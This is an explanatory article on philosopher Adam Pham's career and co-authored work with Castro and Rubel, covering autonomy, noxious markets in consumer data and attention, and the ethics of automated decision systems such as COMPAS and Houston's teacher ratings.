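# Adam Pham, philosopher of agency and technology ethics

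## Who is Adam Pham, and what has he published?

Adam K. Pham is a philosopher who has written on the ethics of markets, personal data and automated decisions. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and taught at the California Institute of Technology until 2022, when he left for a job in data science. He has published only with co-authors, chiefly Clinton Castro and Alan Rubel, who also trained in philosophy at Madison. With them, he has examined when the trade in data and in people's attention should be restricted, what an institution owes the people its software rates, and who is accountable when an organisation blames a bad result on its algorithm.

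### Agency, autonomy and automated decisions

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to direct one's own conduct. Autonomy is the more demanding capacity to form one's own values and ends and to live by them. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham describe autonomy as fundamentally self-government, and they illustrate its requirements with an employer who wants unpaid overtime. If the employer threatens to fire anyone who refuses, an employee who stays late really does want to keep the job, but the threat keeps the choice from being autonomous. The choice is also not autonomous if the employer lies and says the company will fail without the extra hours.

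Two further cases are subtler. In one, the employer keeps asking, and the employee, who sees few other openings, learns to embrace the overtime because that makes it bearable. In the other, the employer values the employee so much that it keeps them where they are and promotes equally qualified colleagues into management. The employee then decides that management was never attractive anyway. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. The employee does what they want in all four cases, so Rubel and his co-authors reject the idea that autonomy is simply doing what one wants.

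Their own account of autonomy combines psychological and social theories. Psychological theories concern whether a person reasons competently and acts on values that are really theirs. Social theories concern whether other people support the person and whether anyone holds arbitrary power over them. Rubel and colleagues hold that full autonomy requires meeting both kinds of condition, and they call their account ecumenical because they hope readers from either camp can accept it. It is perhaps less neutral than that word suggests, since someone who has thought hard about a life of obedience and sincerely embraced it may pass the psychological test but would still lack full autonomy on the combined account.

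They also separate local from global autonomy. A woman who runs most of her life as she pleases, but whose employer ignores her requests for different projects, lacks local autonomy at work. A woman whose family requires her to care for relatives, cook and obey her husband, but leaves the details to her, has some local autonomy but no global autonomy. The distinction matters for their later arguments because it means a single decision can wrong someone without destroying their ability to govern their life.

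An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Examples include a program that rejects loan applications and a tool that gives a judge a risk score before sentencing. Rubel and his co-authors use the term more loosely, and their examples range from Netflix recommendations to the sensors that apply a car's emergency brakes. In the strict sense, an algorithm is only a set of instructions, such as a cookie recipe. They are interested in the software together with the people who use it and the people it affects. They expect to find most of the moral problems in human psychology and social structures, and much less in the technology itself.

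### Education and posts

The philosophy department at the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists Pham's doctorate under 2019–2020. His dissertation was "Essays on The Moral Limits of Markets and Politics", and his adviser was Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics. In the acknowledgements to the 2021 book, Pham also thanks Harry Brighouse, a political philosopher in the same department. The four overtime cases follow a discussion of autonomy in Brighouse's work on school choice. As a graduate student, Pham taught in the philosophy, legal studies and communication departments.

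He then went to Caltech as the Howard E. and Susanne C. Jessen Postdoctoral Instructor in the Humanities, which the Madison department describes as a two-year post. His courses there included "Ethics & AI". According to Caltech's *Postdoctoral Alumni in the Humanities*, he left in 2022 and joined the technical staff of the research department at Channel Precision as a data and machine-learning scientist. Caltech listed the same job as his latest known position when it last updated the list in January 2025, and there is no later public record of his career.

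### The collaborators

Castro finished his doctorate at Madison in 2017–18 with a dissertation on epistemic normativity, the question of what makes a belief right or wrong to hold. He took a tenure-track job at Florida International University and has since returned to Madison. He is an assistant professor in the Information School and works on data ethics, fair machine learning and epistemology, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Clinton Castro* page. Rubel, the senior collaborator, holds a law degree (2003) and a philosophy doctorate (2006), both from Madison, according to the university's *Alan Rubel* page. When the book came out, he was an associate professor in the Information School and in the university's Center for Law, Society & Justice.

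Castro and Pham overlapped as doctoral students, and by 2017 they were presenting a joint paper on consumer data at a conference. They also presented it at the Information School, and Rubel gave them extensive comments. By the spring of 2019 all three were publishing together. It looks as though two students in one department found a third author across campus without the help of a formal group. Madison has a reading group on Ethics, Values, Information, and Law, which the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *EVIL Reading Group* notice describes as a joint venture with the Information School. But according to the schedule on UW-Madison Data Science's *evil reading group* page, the group first met in January 2022, after the book had appeared, and read the book that March.

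### Publications

Pham's known publications, in order:

- 2018: McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model*, study cooperation with a mathematical model. Pham is the third of five authors.
- 2019: Pham and Castro, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argue for regulating the market in consumer scoring data, meaning personal data that companies gather and sell to rate people as customers, borrowers, tenants or employees.
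- 2019: Rubel, Castro and Pham introduce the idea of agency laundering, which is roughly hiding one's own responsibility behind a process or technology, in a paper for the iConference, a meeting of information schools.
- 2019: Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, rework that idea for the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*.
- 2020: Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, examine the market in which users give online services their attention and the services sell it to advertisers.
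- 2020: "Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons", in *Social Theory and Practice*, sets out first versions of several arguments in the later book.
- 2020: "Epistemic Paternalism Online", a chapter in an edited collection, discusses interfering with what people see online for the good of their beliefs.
- 2021: *Algorithms and Autonomy*, from Cambridge University Press, argues that many moral worries about automated decision systems are at bottom worries about autonomy.

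Several of the listed works overlap. Chapter 7 of the book largely reproduces the journal article on agency laundering, and Chapters 3, 4 and 7 all grew out of the article in *Social Theory and Practice*. The chapter on epistemic paternalism has more new material, since it continues from where the earlier piece ended. The two 2019 papers on laundering differ in substance. The conference version relied on a contrast between de facto and de jure power (the power someone actually has and the power the rules give them). In the journal version, Rubel and colleagues dropped that contrast, based the idea on an account of moral responsibility, and added cases about Uber and Houston's schools.

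Online indexes can overstate or understate how much Pham has published. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists chapters of the 2021 book as separate items, which can be mistaken for later publications. Caltech Library's *Pham, Adam K* page lists only the attention economy article. The book is Pham's latest known publication.

### The snowdrift paper

The 2018 paper differs so much in subject from the others that the name alone would not prove it is by the same Adam Pham. The evidence that it is comes from his listed affiliation with the philosophy department at Madison, where the first author, Brian McLoone, had earned a doctorate in 2015–16.

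The paper concerns the snowdrift game. Two drivers want to get home, but a snowdrift blocks the road. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and the effort of clearing the snow is a loss of c, which is less than b. If both shovel, each nets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver nets b − c and the other gets the full b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver does better by shoveling when the other won't.

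Standard evolutionary models assume an infinitely large population and predict a stable mix in which the share of cooperators is (b − c)/(b − c/2), where b is the benefit and c is the cost. When b is 10 and c is 5, that share is two-thirds. McLoone and colleagues instead modelled finite groups in which chance plays a part. At each step one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and the offspring replaces a random member of the group. One type must eventually take over completely, and which one is likely to do so in a large group depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. Below a threshold of about 0.796, the probability that cooperators take over tends to 1 as group size increases, and above it the probability that they die out tends to 1. In the example above the ratio is 0.5, so a large group should end up with only cooperators, whereas the standard model predicts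 that a third would shirk.

The second result is that competition between groups raised cooperation well above what the standard models predict, because groups with more cooperators have higher average fitness and so copy themselves more often. In one set of simulations, McLoone and his co-authors started with 25 groups, each with 10 per cent cooperators, and ran every combination of group size and cost 500 times.

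There are two reasons for caution in applying the threshold to nature. The threshold depends on the assumption that no mutation ever brings a lost type back. Takeover can also be very slow. A group can stay near the mix that the standard model predicts for long periods, so the older model may describe what a biologist would see over shorter spans.

### Which views are Pham's own?

The dissertation is Pham's only known solo work. His name comes first on the consumer data article, second on the attention economy article and last on the book. Rubel was the corresponding author for the journal article on laundering. The order of names may hint at who led each project, but it does not show who thought of which argument.

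Co-authors normally endorse the conclusions they sign, though their grounds may differ. In a footnote to the book, Pham and his two co-authors say they disagree about metaethics, the study of whether there are moral facts and what sort of facts they would be. At least one of them is adamant that there are none, at least one tentatively thinks that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, and at least one has argued that they are real but not natural. They do not say who holds which view, and they add that more than one description may fit the same author. They see no need to settle the matter before doing applied ethics. Readers can therefore credit Pham with a share in the arguments about teachers' scores or data brokers, but cannot infer from them what he thinks morality ultimately is.

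While at Caltech, Pham described his interests as interdisciplinary, lying where value theory, the study of what is good and what matters, meets social science. That description fits his published work better than the narrower labels "action theory" and "moral responsibility". Action theory asks what makes something a person does an action rather than a mere happening, and none of the listed publications takes that as its subject. Responsibility is central to the laundering papers, but there Rubel, Castro and Pham mostly borrow their account of it, and their contribution is how they use it. They say that their account of responsibility's structure closely follows the philosophers Nicole Vincent and Christopher Kutz, who had reworked distinctions drawn by the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart.

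### Advanced AI

Pham has made no known public statement of his own about risks from advanced AI. The closest is a passage in the introduction to the 2021 book, where Rubel and colleagues say that some of the concern about algorithms comes from the hope or fear that machine learning will produce strong forms of AI. A footnote refers readers to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They then set the topic aside, writing that outside a few laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, machine learning mostly means familiar statistical techniques applied to very large datasets, and that they would rather deal with problems people already face than with "ghosts in machines that have not yet begun to haunt us".

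They wrote that before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public, and their description of ordinary machine learning soon became outdated. The three were deciding what to cover, and they don't argue that advanced AI is safe or that people who worry about it are mistaken. Nothing in the passage shows what Pham, who now works in machine learning, thinks about the question.

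## When should a market in personal data or attention be restricted?

Economists usually defend markets on two grounds. Under perfect competition, a market tends towards a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Markets also leave people free to decide what to give up and for what. Pham wrote his dissertation on the limits of markets, and he and Castro ask when a market fails on either ground badly enough to justify restricting it. They take most of their method from the philosopher Debra Satz, who in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) calls a market noxious if it is toxic to important human values, however efficient it may be.

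### Satz's test

Castro and Pham turn the two defences of markets into two criteria, harm and agency, and divide each in two. That gives four dimensions:

- Harm to individuals: some people end up below a level of well-being that a society should not tolerate.
- Harm to society: the market damages the institutions people need in order to take part in democracy. A market in votes would do this even if every buyer and seller came out ahead.
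- Weakened cognitive agency: some of the people trading fall far short of rational choice, as young children and addicts do, and others still hold them to their bargains.
- Vulnerability: one side has urgent needs that leave it in no position to bargain, as with sweatshop workers in poor countries.

Following Satz, they hold that a high enough score on any one dimension can make a market noxious. The scores are informal, with no scale or cut-off, so two readers could agree on all the facts about a market and still disagree about whether it is noxious.

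Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, presents Satz's test differently, as though a market had to both cause harm and reflect weakened agency to count as noxious. A defender of the market would then only need to show that it does little harm. On Castro and Pham's version, a market that harms nobody could still be noxious because it exploits people who cannot choose well or cannot refuse.

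### Consumer scores

Pham and Castro first applied the test in 2019, to the data behind consumer scores, which are numbers that describe people or predict what they will do. They treat the two criteria, harm and agency, as rules of thumb. For harm, they look for serious damage to the people trading, to third parties or to society. For agency, they ask whether people understand what they are exchanging, whether they can count on fair representation, and whether one side needs the deal much more than the other.

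One of their worries about harm is digital redlining. The original redlining began in the 1930s, when American institutions kept neighbourhoods segregated by denying credit in and near Black areas. The extended American postcode can now single out a city block, so a score based on it could draw much the same lines without mentioning race. On agency, they cite surveys in which most Americans wrongly believed it was illegal for shops to use personal data to charge two customers different prices for the same product at the same time. Sellers can be ignorant too. Washington State sold health records that it thought were anonymous, but the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that buyers could work out whose they were.

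A proposal from the 1990s treated lost privacy as an externality, a cost that falls on someone who has no say in the trade, and recommended a formal national market in information to put a price on it. Pham and Castro reply that a market can account for all its costs and still be objectionable, because it may leave some people very badly off or depend on their not understanding the deal.

Pham and Castro base their own remedy on the history of the FICO score, the number that American lenders mainly use to estimate whether a borrower will default. In the 1990s reformers campaigned to regulate it. They were not trying to restrain a market as such, but Pham and Castro argue that the same concerns about harm and agency lay behind the campaign. Anyone who accepts the rules for credit scores should therefore accept similar rules for the newer data. A reader can accept this argument from consistency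 without accepting Satz's whole theory. The argument is much stronger for scores used to decide who gets a flat or a job than for those used to decide who gets a coupon.

The gap they describe was real. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets Americans see their credit files and dispute errors. At a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2019–2020 Congress, a speaker cited the privacy researcher Pam Dixon's finding that most consumer scores came with no comparable protection. But copying the old rules might not close the gap. Upturn's *Knowing the Score* describes how credit bureaus avoid the existing limits by selling marketers figures for a household instead of a person. According to the report, some of the newer data could also open mainstream credit to more people, which is a reason to be careful about restricting its use.

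In *Are Markets in Personal Information Morally Impermissible?*, Mainz (2021) defends such markets against the charge that they exploit the poor. Mainz argues that if poor people sell their data cheaply because they have few options, a ban leaves them with even fewer. Where a market does exploit people, regulators can change its rules, for instance by barring anyone below a certain income from selling. Pham and Castro also want rules rather than a ban, so they can accept much of this argument. But the point about options assumes that people sell their own data. Data brokers gather most of their data without consumers' knowledge, and stopping them from selling it does not take an option away from consumers.

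### What does the attention economy sell?

In their 2020 paper, Castro and Pham split the attention economy into two transactions. Users trade their attention for a service such as YouTube, and the service then auctions that attention to advertisers. Users take part only in the first transaction, but the second funds the service, so the service has a reason to keep them longer than they would otherwise stay.

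Browne and Watzl (2025) argue in *The attention market* that these markets sell influence over attention, meaning the ability to shift what people attend to by changing what they see and hear. Unlike the buyer of a kidney, who gets the kidney, an advertiser gets a chance to steer someone. They conclude that attention markets pose a special threat to autonomy and that the classical liberal defence of free markets does not cover them. That defence works best when people trade what is theirs, and it is hard to see why YouTube should own the power to steer a user's mind. Browne and Watzl's account differs from Castro and Pham's description of the market but supports their conclusion, since a trade in influence could be wrong even if it did users no measurable harm.

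### Harm to users

As evidence of harm to individuals, Castro and Pham rely mainly on *iGen* (2017), in which the psychologist Jean Twenge analysed large American surveys. In a yearly survey of school pupils, social media use was associated with a higher risk of unhappiness (by more than 50 per cent), strong depressive symptoms (more than 25 per cent) and loneliness (more than 10 per cent). Sport and exercise were associated with lower risks of all three. In a separate survey of high-school students, those who spent at least three hours a day on electronic devices were 35 per cent more likely to have a suicide risk factor. These factors ranged from feeling very sad and hopeless for two weeks to attempting suicide.

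Teenagers may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy. Castro and Pham respond to this objection with three studies. They call all three trials, but only one was a randomised experiment. In that 2016 study, Tromholt assigned randomly chosen participants to give up Facebook for a week. They became more satisfied with their lives, concentrated better and were 55 per cent less likely to feel stressed. A week is short, and the participants knew they had quit, so some of the gain may reflect what they expected to feel. In the second study, Kross and colleagues texted college students five times a day and found that Facebook use predicted a later drop in mood and life satisfaction, but a drop in either did not predict more Facebook use. The third, by Shakya and Christakis, found a similar pattern among adults in three years of national survey data.

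The last piece of evidence is timing. Loneliness and depressive symptoms among American teenagers began to climb around 2011, as smartphones spread, and a national survey recorded a 56 per cent rise in diagnosable depression among teenagers between 2010 and 2015. Castro and Pham accept that timing alone proves nothing and rest their case on the combined evidence. Their claim that 95 per cent of first-year college students reported feeling depressed in 2016 is hard to believe and may be a garbled report of a 95 per cent increase.

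The surveys also measured activity outside the market under discussion. The final-year pupils Twenge studied spent about six hours a day on new media, but the largest part, two and a half hours, was texting, which advertising does not usually fund. Any misery that texting causes teenagers would therefore not be a result of auctioning their attention.

Castro and Pham make an exception for older adults. Hutto and colleagues found that older people who often used social media felt less lonely and were more satisfied with their social role. That makes sense, because people's social circles shrink with age and these services help them keep in touch. Like Twenge's finding, this is a correlation and deserves the same caution. If it holds, the case on this dimension is against selling certain services to the young, and gives little support to restricting them for everyone.

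Most of this evidence dates from 2013 to 2017, and newer research gives a less dramatic picture. In 2025 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported two large randomised experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left it for one week, and for Instagram the gain was 0.04. An effect of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

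Studies that follow children over time have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. They reported in 2025 that when a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, more depressive symptoms followed a year later, while symptoms did not predict later use. A University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in early 2026 that time on social media did not predict later symptoms of anxiety or depression. It is reasonable to think that social media harms some young people, but the evidence does not support Castro and Pham's unqualified claim that it causes anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide.

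### Harm to society

The social harms that concern Castro and Pham are polarisation and extremism, which also affect whether citizens can still deliberate together. New media let people with rare interests find one another, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Castro and Pham cite an experiment in which Schkade and colleagues had groups of liberals and groups of conservatives discuss same-sex marriage, affirmative action and global warming. In almost every group, members held more extreme views after the discussion than before it.

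But the experiment tested group discussion, not an advertising-funded feed. Their most disturbing example, the forum 8chan, where the Christchurch and Poway killers spent time before their attacks, doesn't test one either. They attribute extremists' success there to the site's stance on free expression. The account of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, is more closely linked to the market. He said that watch time was the priority when he worked at YouTube and that the recommendation algorithm was not optimising for truth or balance.

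Castro and Pham also compare new media with American political talk radio, which grew after 1987, when broadcasters no longer had to follow the fairness doctrine. Talk radio also gave partisan material to a loyal audience and sold advertisers access to it. But listeners could switch it off, and the next station had no record of what they had heard, whereas apps send notifications and sites pass on what a user has just watched. The comparison makes it plausible that advertising rewards divisive content, but also shows that the problem is older than the attention economy and does not depend on its technology.

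### Hooks and habits

As evidence of weakened cognitive agency, Castro and Pham cite the industry's own advice. Nir Eyal's design guide *Hooked* teaches developers to build user habits in four steps. First, a trigger, such as a notification, brings the user to the app. The user then does something easy, such as checking messages, in the hope of a reward. The reward varies between visits, from many likes to a picture of an acquaintance's cat. Finally, the user invests something, such as a photo or a list of contacts, which makes another round more likely. Eyal compares the variable reward to a slot machine and writes that it suppresses brain areas associated with judgment and reason. Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, said that the company's founders knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology.

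This step relies on a crude psychology in which users either choose freely or are driven by a surge of dopamine, when most behaviour involves some of each. What people attend to depends on what stands out, what they have learned to value and what they are trying to do, and an automatic habit may have begun with many deliberate choices. The term "addiction" fits a minority of heavy users much better than everyone who checks a phone too often. In addition, Eyal and Parker describe what designers intended, which is weaker evidence of the designs' effects than direct measurement would be.

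The objection damages the claim that apps bypass reason, but not the more modest claim that a company can wear down someone's control over their own conduct without eliminating it. If a firm tunes a product to bring people back more often than they would like, that is a concern about agency even if every visit is partly a choice. How serious the concern is depends on how well the tuning works, and the paper's evidence on this is mostly testimony from people who had products or books to sell.

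### Can people leave?

The argument from vulnerability rests on the threat of exclusion and needs no theory of the brain. In 2015, 97 per cent of American final-year pupils used social media, and one teenager told Twenge that people who stayed off it might miss out on plans. Adults face similar pressure, since clients may expect to do business on WhatsApp or WeChat and friends organise weddings on Facebook. Castro and Pham stress that even someone who understands exactly how these products work must still use them or accept exclusion.

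A defender of the market can reply that people are getting a good deal. Billions accept advertisements in return for free services, and many could pay for a version without advertisements or install a blocker. Missing a party is also much less serious than the desperation of a sweatshop worker, which is Castro and Pham's own example of vulnerability. But continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction when what a person loses by leaving depends on what everybody else does. Every pupil in a class might prefer that none of them used an app, yet each might still use it to avoid being the only one without it.

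If the average harm to mental health is small, Castro and Pham can no longer claim that the market's noxiousness is beyond plausible doubt. The score for harm to individuals might still be more than trivial, because Satz is concerned with people who fall below a tolerable minimum, and a few people can be badly hurt even when the average harm is small. Someone would have to identify those people and show that the service hurt them.

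The agency side would lose much less. If one dimension is enough, vulnerability alone could in principle support the verdict, but only weakly, since the telephone also became hard to live without and few people think the market for it is noxious. The better argument is that people cannot easily leave and the firm earns more the longer it keeps them. This is the strongest part of the paper, and it does not depend on Twenge's correlations. It would not be sufficient on Campbell's reading of the test, which also requires the market to do serious harm.

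### Labels, taxes and bans

Castro and Pham model their remedy on tobacco warning labels. The US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, and Congress required warning labels a year later. The share of Americans who recognised smoking as a cause of heart disease rose from 41 per cent in 1954 to 91 per cent in 2013. Apps might likewise open with an unskippable warning that excessive screen time endangers mental health. In a milder version, the industry would set up a board to rate apps for screen time, much as the video game industry's board assigns age ratings. Castro and Pham would also limit children's access. They prefer labels because they want to strengthen people's agency rather than override it.

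The newer evidence weakens the case for warning labels more than any other part of the argument. A label strengthens agency only if it is true, and a government notice that overstates the danger would mislead the people it was meant to inform. The history of tobacco also supports labels less than Castro and Pham suggest. The passage they quote on what reduced smoking lists higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free rules alongside pack warnings and media campaigns. Labels also do little for people who already know the risks and cannot leave. Castro and Pham say they would no longer worry about vulnerability if services made their real purpose plain and let users opt out of the hooks. A law requiring this opt-out would follow from their argument more directly than a health warning does.

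Campbell agrees that the market is noxious but thinks labels miss the main wrong, which is treating attention as a commodity at all. He argues that if selling organs is wrong, nudging people away from selling theirs does not address the whole problem. He wants the law to end the business model but let the platforms continue to operate on fees. He cites in support a right to attention, which Bartlomiej Chomanski derives from a right to mental integrity. The reasoning is that whatever makes it wrong to interfere with someone's body also makes it wrong to interfere with their mind.

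Such a right does not settle whether the market should be restricted, because people can waive it, as a basketball player does by shooting free throws in front of a hostile crowd. Users who accept advertisements in exchange for free videos may have waived it too. Campbell answers that consenting itself takes attention, and that these services use stimuli so hard to ignore that they undermine the ability to consent. His case therefore depends on how powerful the stimuli are, and the psychology on that question is uncertain, which also weakens the argument about hooks.

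A tax would be a middle course. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, treat attention as a common good at risk of over-exploitation and propose a Pigouvian tax on capturing it, which would make businesses pay for the costs they impose on others. A government would need an estimate of the harm to set the rate, and research on young people has not yet produced one. Campbell's ban would not require that estimate, but it would have to define what it covers. Castro and Pham trace the business model to the 1830s, when *The New York Sun* began to make its money by selling its readers' attention to advertisers. Campbell sees nothing wrong in principle with advertising in a shopping centre or before a film, so his law would have to distinguish those from a feed that reaches people even in the bedroom.

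## What does an automated decision owe the person it is about?

Companies and public bodies use the data they buy and collect to make decisions about people. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel and two colleagues argue that an automated decision system can wrong someone by failing to respect their autonomy. They also accept much of the more common criticism that these systems harm people, discriminate between groups or are too opaque to check. They test their idea on several American court cases, including one about a prison sentence in Wisconsin and one about teachers in Houston.

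### Loomis and Houston

In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Eric Loomis then crashed the car and ran. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) write in *Introduction* that Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three more serious charges, but the plea deal let the judge treat the allegations behind them as true.

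The judge ordered a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe. COMPAS combines a defendant's criminal record with information about work, housing, friends and drug use. Loomis's bar chart showed a high risk on all three of its measures: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a violent offence. The report warned that the scores were meant for planning supervision and treatment, not for deciding how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them at sentencing. The book puts the sentence at sixteen and a half years, but the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 note on the case reports six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

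Loomis appealed. He could not examine the formula, which was a trade secret, and nobody had tested the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the inputs, since most came from his record or his own answers. The court required future reports to include warnings about the tool's limits. In the acknowledgements, Rubel discloses that Ann Walsh Bradley, the justice who wrote the opinion, has been a mentor to him, and says this does not affect the analysis.

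The Houston school district began rating teachers in 2012 with EVAAS, a value-added model, or statistical method that tries to isolate a teacher's own effect on pupils' test results. The district aimed to "exit" 85 per cent of teachers whom the model rated ineffective. In each of the first three years it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of them, and a court found that the scores were its only grounds for doing so. Because the software company kept the method secret, teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct clerical errors. Each score depended on everyone else's, so fixing one meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district and perhaps changing other teachers' results.

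The federal court held that using the scores was rational enough to pass the loosest constitutional test, but it was troubled that teachers had no meaningful way to check them. It only allowed the teachers' fair-procedure claim to go to trial, though Rubel and colleagues describe the ruling as a finding that the district had violated their right to fair procedure. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

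Harm and bias do not fully explain what went wrong in either case. Loomis might have received the same sentence without the scores, and he is White, whereas the tool's errors fall more heavily on Black defendants. Losing a job harms a teacher, but a school may be right to dismiss a bad one. Opacity is a better explanation, but it leaves open why the person is entitled to know.

### Reasonable endorsement

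For Pham and his co-authors, that reason is autonomy, the capacity to form one's own values and live by them. They draw on several moral theories to get from autonomy to a rule about software. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, which Derek Parfit took to rule out treating them in ways to which they could not rationally consent. John Rawls described reasonable people as those who will keep to fair terms of cooperation if others do too. T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

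The authors think these views agree on enough to support what they call the Reasonable Endorsement Test. Under this test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that every person subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it suits their own values or because they can see it as fair terms for living together. The test therefore doesn't require a teacher who loses a job to welcome the result, only that the teacher could accept how the school reached it.

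Whether people could endorse a system depends on four considerations, which the authors introduce through IMPACT, Washington, DC's system for rating teachers. The city fired teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2 per cent in 2010 and the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. Much of the score came from a value-added model. The American Statistical Association has warned that rankings from such models are unstable, and that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' scores to their teachers. Both points bear on one of the four considerations, reliability, by which the authors mean consistent accuracy.

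Responsibility matters even if a model measures learning perfectly. A teacher could accept a low score for setting unsuitable work, but not for having a classroom without air conditioning. Nor should teachers lose marks for failing to do what nobody should ask of them, such as buying snacks for the class. The stakes matter too, since a teacher might accept a flawed score as private feedback but not as grounds for dismissal. The last consideration is relative burden, which counts against a system that treats one group worse for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or adds to a disadvantage the group already has.

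Houston's system clearly fails this test. Jobs and reputations were at stake, the scores were fragile, and teachers were not responsible for other people's typing errors. The authors cite a newspaper and radio analysis of the same model in Ohio as evidence of unequal burden. Average scores there were two and a half times as high in districts with a median family income above $35,000 as in poorer ones. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in teaching, but Houston's system would fail the test even without the Ohio evidence.

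Loomis's case is less straightforward. Researchers linked to Northpointe put COMPAS's accuracy at about 68 per cent, which Pham and his co-authors call moderate. The questionnaire asks about things no defendant controls, such as how old they were when their parents separated and whether a parent ever went to jail. The stakes are also as high as they can be in Wisconsin, because defendants can go to prison. Pham and his co-authors conclude that defendants could not reasonably endorse this use of the scores, though they might endorse using them to plan drug treatment or housing. They reject Loomis's complaint that the tool counted his sex against him, because men commit some crimes more often than women do, and ignoring sex could make women look more dangerous than they are.

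### When a score is accurate but unequal

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as White ones. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same risk level reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both can be true, as the authors show with an imaginary tool that sorts 450 defendants:

| Risk group | Black defendants | White defendants |
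|---|---|---|
| High | 200, of whom 160 reoffend | 50, of whom 40 reoffend |
| Low | 100, of whom 20 reoffend | 100, of whom 20 reoffend |

Defendants labelled high-risk have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending whether they are Black or White, so the tool meets Northpointe's standard. But it wrongly labels 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13 per cent) and 10 of the 150 White defendants (7 per cent) as high-risk. The gap is wider by ProPublica's measure, which counts only defendants who do not reoffend. The tool wrongly labels a third of those Black defendants and a ninth of those White defendants. The gap arises because the recorded reoffending rate is 60 per cent for Black defendants and 40 per cent for White defendants.

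The authors add that Black and white residents of this imaginary town use drugs at similar rates, but police stop and search Black residents more often. They compare the tool with another that makes errors equally often for both races, in a town where the police do not discriminate. White defendants do worse under the second tool and Black defendants do no better, yet the second tool seems less objectionable. The authors infer that relative burden matters separately from reliability, responsibility and stakes.

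The inference is open to an objection that has not been published. The two towns differ in their policing as well as their tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unequal errors. And if police catch one group more often for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests well may poorly predict offending, which is what matters to a judge. The example still supports the narrower point that a court should not add to an injustice that began with the police.

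### How much work does "reasonable" do?

Three further objections to the test also have no published source. One is that the word "reasonable" does not settle much on its own. Pham and his co-authors admit that they cannot give a general account of what it is reasonable to ask of people, because it varies so much between fields. They also don't weight the four considerations. The Houston case can be decided without weights because all four considerations point the same way, but a tool that is fairly accurate, somewhat unequal and used for moderately important decisions would be much harder to judge.

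The test may also be circular. The authors avoid starting from fairness because they think it is usually the conclusion of an argument. They also note that no single statistical measure captures everything people mean by it. Yet their account of reasonable endorsement refers to "fair terms of social cooperation", so a reader needs some idea of fairness to apply it. The four considerations supply part of that idea. With them, the test helps organise an argument about a system but doesn't provide a procedure for resolving it.

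The last is that human decisions might fail too. Judges also consider family and employment, and their reasoning can be inconsistent and hard to audit. The authors accept that many of their arguments apply to people as well as software. They answer that a system isn't justifiable just because it improves on what came before, since a better one may be available. Their example is a health-care tool that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It used past spending to predict need, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The tool probably helped patients of both races compared with having no tool, but a version that predicted health directly treated them much more equally.

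That answer works when someone can point to the better version. When nobody can, the comparison with human judges matters more than Pham and his co-authors allow. They draw on Scanlon's view that it is unreasonable to reject an arrangement if every alternative would burden others at least as much. A defendant's case against COMPAS therefore depends partly on how well judges decide without it.

### What people are entitled to know

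A decision can also wrong someone by leaving them uninformed. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job because a background check attributed to her the drug charge of another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, which ran the check, had enough information to tell the two women apart, but its instant product didn't use it, and the company said it could not alter its sources. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her.

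Carmen Arroyo knew even less. She wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. The manager of her apartment complex used a screening program, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. The manager turned him away, though he had never been convicted of a crime.

Pham and his coauthors argue that one purpose of information is to support practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values. People have a claim to information when a system has restricted them in an important part of life and the information would help them correct or reduce the effect. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors or is presented as judging people on what they have done. People may also demand that false data be corrected.

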